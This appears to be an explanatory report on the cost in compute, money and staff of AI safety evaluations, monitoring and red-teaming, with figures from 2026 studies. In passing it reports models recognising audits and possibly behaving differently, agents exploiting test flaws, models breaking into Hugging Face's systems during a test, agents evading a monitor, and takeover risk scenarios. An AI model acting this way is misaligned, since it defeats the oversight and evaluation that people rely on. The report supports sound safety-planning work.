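cost = model versions × tasks × attempts per task × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading cost per attempt)

The model versions tested may include snapshots from training, or the same model with and without its safety training. Testers repeat each task because a model's answers vary between attempts.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with 820 questions, shows how many tokens a simple test can use. At five attempts per question and about 13,700 tokens per attempt, the 4,100 attempts use about 56 million tokens. Running the benchmark on 47 combinations of model and reasoning level therefore takes about 2.6 billion tokens, excluding those used for grading and for trial and error during setup.

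The price per token varies a lot between models. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers of almost the same length to the same questions, but Haiku cost $11 and Opus $57. All 504 runs in that evaluation cost $130, including $3.36 for a cheap model that graded the answers.

Agents use far more tokens, because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation before each step. If every step adds *c* tokens, then after *n* steps the agent has read

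c × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. That is 120*c* for 15 steps and 465*c* for 30, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the reading. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas that cost $11,364 to develop, reports that tokens often grew faster than the limit on messages. Replacing old steps with a summary slows this growth, and providers give a discount on text that the model has recently processed.

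### Failures cost more than successes

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested nine models as agents on 341 problems in advanced mathematics. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem and could spend up to $200 on it. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 at list prices for outside customers.

| Result | Runs | Total cost | Cost per run |
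|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1,700 | $47,900 | $28 |
| Not solved | 1,369 | $77,700 | $57 |
| All runs | 3,069 | $125,600 | $41 |

Failed runs accounted for 61.8 percent of the spending. An agent can stop once it finds a proof, but otherwise it keeps going until it gives up or runs out of budget. The researchers also told agents to try again if they gave up before spending a tenth of the budget.

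The bill therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. If every run had used its full $200, the total would have been $613,800, almost five times the actual amount. A developer that uses the average cost of an older, easier set of tasks to budget for a harder set will probably run short of money. Safety evaluators can't avoid difficult tasks, since a first success on one may be the earliest sign of a dangerous ability.

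An auditor can't safely use one model's evaluation cost to estimate another's. On the 129 problems that all nine models solved, Kimi K3 typically cost about 11 times as much as the cheapest model on the same problem. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay list prices, but it does use chips that could be used for other work.

### Audits that imitate real use

Checking whether a model behaves well usually requires another model, whereas software can check a proof. In an audit with Petri, an open-source tool, one AI model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer environment. The model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. Capable models can often tell that such a scenario is a test and may behave differently as a result.

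*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses extra compute to make the scenarios more convincing. In the most thorough version, the auditing model writes four candidates for its next action and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picks the most realistic candidate. Each turn of the audit takes 32 calls, compared with 2 in an ordinary audit: 12 to the auditing model, 8 to the critic, 11 for comparisons and 1 for the reply from the model under test.

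For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this change raised the cost of an audit more than twentyfold, from $0.93 to $19.20. The researchers showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. It chose the audit 10 percent of the time before the change and 26 percent after. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 2 to 7 percent. Both models could still usually recognise the test despite the higher cost.

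The researchers tried a second method too, which runs the model inside real coding tools such as Claude Code. The two sets of experiments cost roughly this much:

| Expense | Refined scenarios | Real coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Running the audits | $91,000 | $10,000 |
| Judging how realistic they were | $59,000 | $33,200 |
| Scoring the behaviour again with newer judges | $9,000 to $17,000 | $500 |
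| Total | about $160,000 | about $44,000 |

Judging accounts for more than 40 percent of the first total and about 77 percent of the second. Routine testing would need less judging, because the researchers judged many audits repeatedly to check their methods. Running 149 audits of Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $139 in the ordinary version and $2,860 in the refined one. But a plan that budgets only for running the tests could miss a large part of the cost. The totals leave out $32,000 that Ahlqvist and colleagues spent on pilots and earlier versions of the refined scenarios.

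A programming mistake also raised the cost of the refined audits. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for text stored from an earlier call, and 25 percent extra to store it. The researchers' code stored the shared transcript together with text that changed on every call, so they kept paying the surcharge and almost never got the discount. The refined audits of Sonnet 4.6 cost $38.10 each, and the $19.20 is the researchers' estimate of the cost with the mistake fixed. A similar mistake could make an auditor's cost estimate wrong by a factor of two even if every quantity in the formula were right.

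### The token budget changes the result

A tester decides how many tokens an agent may use before the test stops. If the limit is too low, an agent that could have solved the task fails, and the score understates its ability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, for a total of 23,880 runs, and could submit several answers per attempt. Only five of the ten attempts included feedback on whether each answer was right.

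| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

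The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 percent. But on HealthBench, a limit more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

The effect was large in cybersecurity, where the researchers reran earlier AISI tests with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. Models solved about 8 percent of the narrower tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest tasks the leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability would take a skilled person about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a low fixed limit also makes progress look slower than it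 is.

The scoring behind these gains is somewhat generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. This scoring is more realistic for cybersecurity, since an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

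Published evaluations rarely give enough detail to judge whether the limit was high enough. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 didn't state a token limit, 34 the number of attempts per task, and 57 a cost limit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the compute and number of samples a test requires, how they counted its cost, and any difference between planned and actual resources.

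The same gap makes promises hard to audit. Companies that sign the EU's code agree to give evaluators "adequate" compute. AISI's narrower cybersecurity suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each could use up to 888 million tokens at the lower of AISI's two limits and 17.75 billion at the higher one. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, testing one model would cost at most $888 or $17,750. A developer could call either amount adequate, but the two tests could produce very different results for the same model. AISI is working on a better standard, the "minimum informative budget", which a tester would find by raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks. An auditor can't price that in advance either, but can check whether the developer followed the procedure.

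### How long testing takes

Testers can run many tasks at once, so the time an evaluation takes doesn't simply follow its cost. Roughly,

elapsed time = setup + running time + reruns + checking

where the running time is whichever is longer: the longest single run, or the total of all the runs divided by the number that can run at once.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs that take 2 hours each on average, and the longest takes 20 hours. Running ten at a time takes 200 hours, or more than eight days. Running 100 at a time takes about 20 hours, provided the longest run starts first. Running all 1,000 at once saves no more time, because the longest run still takes 20 hours. If that run took 40 hours, the evaluation would take twice as long, but its cost would barely change.

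Replacing one long attempt with several short ones can shorten the wait, but it changes what the test measures. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse. Some problems need one long, unbroken attempt, and for those the longest run sets the minimum time, however many chips the developer has.

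The human work in an evaluation often takes longer than the computation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The task-running software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check whether an agent earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. More chips would do little to shorten this work. An auditor comparing an evaluation with a fixed waiting period before release should use the full one to two weeks.

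### Measuring people first

Some evaluations need data on human performance before they can be used to measure a model. METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR establishes a task's length with a human baseline, which it gets by paying skilled professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed.

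The working time needed is

hours = tasks × successful attempts wanted × hours per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The following illustration assumes three successful attempts per task, a success rate of one half, pay of $100 an hour and 31 tasks, which is how many tasks of eight hours or more METR had in early 2026.

| Length of each task | Human working time | Cost |
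|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 186 hours | $18,600 |
| 8 hours | 1,488 hours | $148,800 |
| 40 hours | 7,440 hours | $744,000 |

At 40 hours per task, the baselines would cost about six times as much as all of AutoformBench and take almost four years of one person's full-time work. The developer pays for the baselines only once per set of tasks, but pays for tokens again with every model. Token costs also grow with task length. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with human working time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 60 to 100 percent more tokens.

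METR has mostly not paid for long baselines. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its results for strong models became correspondingly imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

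Choices in the analysis also matter more near that ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single model's horizon.

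The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety plan that sets a threshold in hours should specify how the developer will measure it.

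*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Tasks like this avoid the limits of automatic scoring, but the grading cost in the formula becomes hours of expert time.

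### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Testers can save money by repeating only the tasks whose results are uncertain, a form of adaptive sampling. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at each of 300 such tasks would take 1,800 runs. A tester could instead make two attempts at each task and add four more only where the first two disagree. If the model solves each mixed task half the time, the first two attempts would disagree on about 50 tasks, and the total would fall to about 800 runs.

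This saving makes rare successes easy to miss. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail twice in a row 81 percent of the time, and the tester will then record the task as beyond its ability. That may not matter for a product comparison, but someone trying to misuse the model can keep trying.

A smaller set of tasks saves money more predictably. To measure variation between runs, Arnal and colleagues picked 72 of their 341 problems, spread across subjects and difficulty, and ran two models three times on each. Each model got the same result all three times on 69 of the 72, so repeated attempts add little for this benchmark. Using only the 72 problems would cut the number of runs by almost 80 percent. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the margin of error would grow from about 5 percentage points to about 12 if the 72 were a random sample.

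Smaller sets of scenarios are less likely to reveal rare misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 50 of their 149 scenarios for some experiments to save money. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of scenarios, 149 audits would have a 78 percent chance of catching it at least once, compared with 40 percent for 50 audits.

Removing the tasks that existing models fail saves a lot of money, because failures are so expensive, but it can hide most of a new model's lead. AutoformBench had 125 problems that every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed, and Astra failed 59 of them too. These 125 problems accounted for 52 percent of the spending. On the full benchmark, Astra solved 281 problems and the next-best model solved 211. Without the 125 problems, Astra's lead would have shrunk from 70 problems to 4, with scores of 215 and 211.

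Lower token limits have a similar drawback, since they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI is trying to predict results at high limits from runs that use fewer tokens. Any such method would need rechecking on each generation of models, because newer models have been benefiting more from extra tokens.

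## Dividing compute between safety work, monitoring and other uses

Evaluations are one of several safety activities that need chips, and a developer can't get more chips at short notice. One frontier developer reports that it obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the chips, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In any given week, then, the total is fixed:

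capability research + safety research + monitoring + serving customers + idle chips = total compute

Safety research here means work that makes models less likely to cause harm, and it includes evaluations. If a plan promises more safety research and more monitoring without disrupting service to customers, the developer has to cut capability research or find idle chips.

### One week at Anthropic

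Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

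According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. An automated monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most urgent to people. If each takes 30 minutes to read, that is about 25 hours of work a week, so the main running cost of this monitoring is probably compute.

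From July 13 to 20, safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The company called this a conservative estimate. It excluded work that improved both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run the safety classifiers that screen for misuse. The first omission could be large. If a tenth of research compute served both purposes, the safety share could be 6 or 16 percent, depending on whether that work counted as safety research.

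The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. Gan cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which reports that at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that went to research, safety research would get about 4.4 percent of the total. But some of it went to free users and internal use, so the real share could well be lower.

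A single week may also be unrepresentative. If Anthropic had started a training run that week that raised its research compute by half, the same safety work would have been 4 percent of the total. The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, which makes the share a poor measure of effort. An auditor can still use it to measure how much of the compute went to safety work.

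News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute in research done by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used. An auditor should check Anthropic's definition before using the figure. Outsiders have had little chance yet to check the underlying data, though Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to it.

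### What monitoring displaces

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20 percent compute overhead, but only to the riskiest work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company introduced the monitoring in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company, during a test.

Suppose a developer extended such a system to everything and had no idle chips. Every 100 units of work would then need 120 units of compute, so the existing chips could support only 100 ÷ 120, or 83 percent, of the previous work. Other work would fall by one sixth. In general,

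work that fits = total compute ÷ (1 + overhead × share of work covered)

With an overhead of 20 percent, the formula gives these results.

| Share of work covered | Fall in other work |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 100 percent | 16.7 percent |

If the developer protects some uses of compute, the others must be cut more. Gan's baseline gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If the developer monitored everything without cutting safety research or customer service, capability research would shrink by about a third, from 50 percent of compute to about 33 percent.

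Monitoring displaces less other work when a developer has idle chips. A developer with 7 percent of its chips idle could monitor about 38 percent of its work without displacing anything, provided that it could use those chips and wasn't keeping them as spares. OpenAI introduced its monitoring while its largest planned training run was on hold, so it may have had capacity available that it would need later. The company also said it wouldn't bill customers for the overhead, but it still needs chips to run the monitoring.

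Other safeguards now need much less compute. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers that guard against attempts to bypass its models' safety training added about 24 percent to the compute needed to answer users. In January 2026 it reported about 1 percent for a redesigned version. The new design is a cascade like the one in Anthropic's 2024 plans. For example, a check that adds 0.5 percent on every exchange, followed by a classifier that adds 25 percent on one exchange in fifty, would add 1 percent overall.

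OpenAI's overhead might fall in the same way, but its system monitors agents, so it has to assess long sequences of actions, many of them ambiguous, while Anthropic's classifiers detect particular kinds of dangerous content. An auditor should therefore record the date of every overhead figure and test a plan at a low overhead as well as at 20 percent.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

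The words "to date" mean that the percentage applies to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If the company set aside a fifth of those chips and its total kept growing, the team's share of the total would shrink.

| Time since the pledge | Share if total compute doubles every year | Share if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 year | 10 percent | 5 percent |
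| 2 years | 5 percent | 1.25 percent |
| 4 years | 1.25 percent | 0.08 percent |

The six-month column is a fast case, but Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while spending a negligible share of its compute on the team by 2027.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the compute it was promised and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

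In newer proposals, it also matters which compute a percentage is measured against. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety before models score 205 on an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Under Gan's baseline split, a quarter of research compute would be less than 14 percent of all compute. ptd chose 25 percent because safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost. But that cost includes concrete and pipes, so the comparison doesn't establish what share of a developer's chips safety research could use productively.

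### Taking it from customers or from research

A developer with no idle chips must take any extra compute for safety research from customers or capability research. Gan models this choice for a single developer during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. The model divides compute only among safety research, capability research and customers, so it has no separate term for monitoring.

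Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. At the baseline split of 50, 5 and 45 percent, the period lasts 18 months and people have a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that each use has diminishing returns:

- The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share slows it to 71 percent of its previous pace and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.
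- Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of safety compute. Tripling safety's share from 5 to about 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent.
- The value of the service to customers rises with the square root of the compute that serves them, so the first chips taken away cost them the least.

A regulator then tries to minimise the risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

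If customers give up all the extra compute, their share falls to 45 percent × 0.885², or 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises to 14.8 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The regulator can reduce the risk further, to 51 percent, by giving safety research more than a third of all compute at first and less later. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger from everything that follows, and customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and chips scarcer.

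Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so at this allocation it reduces hazard by 25 percent more per unit of compute. (Hazard is risk accumulated over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−hazard</sup>.) But customers wait longer for better models, and possibly also for the chips that capability research will release when the period ends.

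Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. Gan compares the hazard removed per unit of service that customers lose.

| Customers' share after the period ends | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of the total | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45 percent of the total | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research if customers can later use all the released chips, but more expensive if they can use none. The two sources cost the same when customers' later share of those chips is 63.5 percent.

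At this budget, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. Front-loading safety research lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points compared with giving it a constant share of compute. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points in the detailed schedules Gan tested.

The threshold of 63.5 percent is sensitive to the inputs. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, however many chips customers can use later. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that this applies to Anthropic, but an estimate for OpenAI in 2025 puts research and development at about half of compute spending, so the better source could differ between companies. The better source also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. When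 Gan replaced the square root with a fourth root, taking compute from research lost less value in both rows of the table. With a power of three quarters, taking it from customers lost less in both.

Gan describes the risk figures as consequences of the assumed scenario, not as estimates. For example, Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet. If the research were a tenth as productive, customers would be the cheaper source even if they could use none of the released chips. The starting risk matters less to the choice. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, front-loaded safety research reduces it to about 14 percent, and the threshold stays the same.

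Gan also tested what happens if the regulator must set the shares before knowing how safety research works. In most cases, a fixed split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split chosen with that knowledge. The exception was safety research that also advances capability, where the gap reached 5.9 points if customers could use the released chips. Anthropic's 6 percent excludes this kind of work, so the size of that work would be worth publishing separately.

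### Logging where the compute goes

Promises about shares of compute are hard to enforce without records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to keep such records. For every job, companies would log the hours of chip time, the type of chip, when the job ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any other jobs or agents the job started. For customer use, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the results later went into training. Companies would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs using both AI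 and human judgement, and estimate how many chips were idle.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods and an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, sampled in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute belonged in the capability category, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise a misclassified project from its description.

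The second half of the proposal moves compute away from capability research. An accompanying post by Larsen and Dean (2026), also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gives an example.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 percent | 11 percent |
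| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

Customer use that feeds back into training counts towards capability, which brings the capability totals to 66 and 20 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but the category that gets 4 out of 68 in the first column has 5.9 percent of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's disclosure. After the change, that category would get 37 percent of research compute but only 11 percent of the total, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. In both columns, the safeguard classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers. If their overhead fell to 1 percent, as Anthropic's did, most of that compute would be free for other work.

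Under Gan's square-root rule, cutting capability research's share of compute from 64 to 19 percent would slow it to about 54 percent of its previous pace. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

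All of this depends on what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend erring toward a broad definition, because a company under a cap has reason to relabel capability research as safety work. But the company would also have reason to drop safety research that also improves capabilities, since all of it would count against the cap.

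Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to evade the rules. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent. An auditor could still confirm a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but couldn't tell whether safety research had grown from 4 to 8 percent.

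## Staffing red teams and outside evaluation

Outsiders can check a company's compute records only if qualified people have the time, the company's permission and no stake in the result. Developers also want these people to attack their models and test them before release. Known outside assessments in 2026 range from one person working for three weeks to six people working for four months. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31.

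### Counting the work

The labour needed for a red team or an outside evaluation is roughly

person-weeks = systems × risk areas × person-weeks per area × rounds of testing

A person-week is one person's full-time work for a week. Testing takes several rounds because the developer fixes the weaknesses testers find, and the testers then check the fixes. If each round has a probability q of finding something serious enough to require another, the average number of rounds is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − q). The average is two rounds if q is one half and four if q is three quarters.

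Risk areas require different skills, so an auditor has to calculate the staffing for each one separately. This table uses invented numbers for one system and assumes two rounds of testing in the eight weeks before release.

| Skill | Person-weeks per round | Person-weeks for two rounds | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Cyber security | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Machine learning | 20 | 40 | 5 |
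| General testing | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 16 |

Four such releases a year take 480 person-weeks, or about 11 people working 44 weeks each. But the company needs 16 people before each release, and 30 if two releases coincide.

The mix of skills matters as much as the total. The earlier example of 100 specialists assumed that anyone could do any job, but a general tester can't stand in for a biologist. A company with 16 testers, only one of them a biologist, would still need 20 weeks for its biology tests instead of eight. If the tests involve classified information, only specialists with security clearance can run them, and a new recruit may still be waiting for clearance when the model comes out.

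Evaluators also want to test more systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Companies use models internally long before that, and some risks come from a company's monitoring and procedures. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. If testers examined three earlier snapshots of each model as thoroughly as the final version, the 480 person-weeks would become 1,920, enough work for 44 people. Lighter tests on the snapshots would take less work.

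### What recent assessments took

METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29. That is about 28 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

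The main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. As part of the same assessment, the team wrote METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

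Other projects were much smaller or larger. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models.

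| Assessment | People | Duration | Person-weeks, if full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR, AI acceleration at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | 28 |
| Apollo Research, subversion at OpenAI (planned) | 6 | 4 months | 104 |

The largest project takes about 35 times as much labour as the smallest, so a promise of "outside evaluation" is little help in estimating how many evaluators a company needs.

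Headcounts can mislead too, so an auditor should also ask for person-weeks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's. If the same six people did the acceleration assessment, they spent an average of about 40 percent of their time on it.

Even a deep assessment takes few people by a frontier developer's standards. Anthropic's Risk Report schedule calls for two to four reviews a year. At the 28 person-weeks METR spent on its review, that is steady work for one to three people. But METR's review covered only one kind of risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the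 company's internal version of the report.

METR's finding could also increase the demand for testing. A company that tests at fixed steps in capability would run twice as many tests a year if the pace of progress doubled. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the historical one, so a company planning for twice as many tests might need 50% more testers than it planned for, or about a third fewer.

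### How much software can replace

Anthropic's automated red team matched or beat people in all 24 comparisons, which shows that software can do some of this work. But 24 comparisons is a small sample. If they were independent, a system with a 12 percent chance of losing each one would have about a 5 percent chance of losing none.

The software helps most with repeat rounds, because it can attack a repaired filter again within days. But breaking a filter is an unusually convenient task to automate, with a fixed target and a clear test of success. Other parts of a red team's job have neither. The labour that remains is

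remaining share = 1 − (share of work that software can do × saving on that work)

Suppose attacks on filters make up 80 percent of the general testers' work in the earlier table, and software saves 90 percent of the labour on them. The general testers' 40 person-weeks fall to about 11, and the company needs two of them instead of five. If attacks are only 20 percent of the biologists' work, and the rest is judging how dangerous the answers are, their 20 person-weeks fall only to 16.4, and the company still needs three biologists. If attacks are 50 percent of the biologists' work, the company needs only two.

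Software can also create work for specialists. If it found 500 successful attacks and a biologist needed 30 minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The company could reduce this by grouping similar attacks, though someone would have to check the groups.

METR's trial of model-designed evaluations suggests that developers still need people to decide what to test. The exercise at OpenAI uncovered ways for an agent to avoid the monitor, which software might also have found. But it also revealed that when the exercise began, the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. An automated attacker aimed at the monitor could easily have missed this gap, because the monitor didn't cover those runs.

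### Six companies and one deadline

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

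The deadline is for hiring the auditors, who have no set date to finish. A company could meet it with an assessment like METR's first one at Anthropic, which would take 18 person-weeks across all six companies, or with one like Apollo's, which would take 624.

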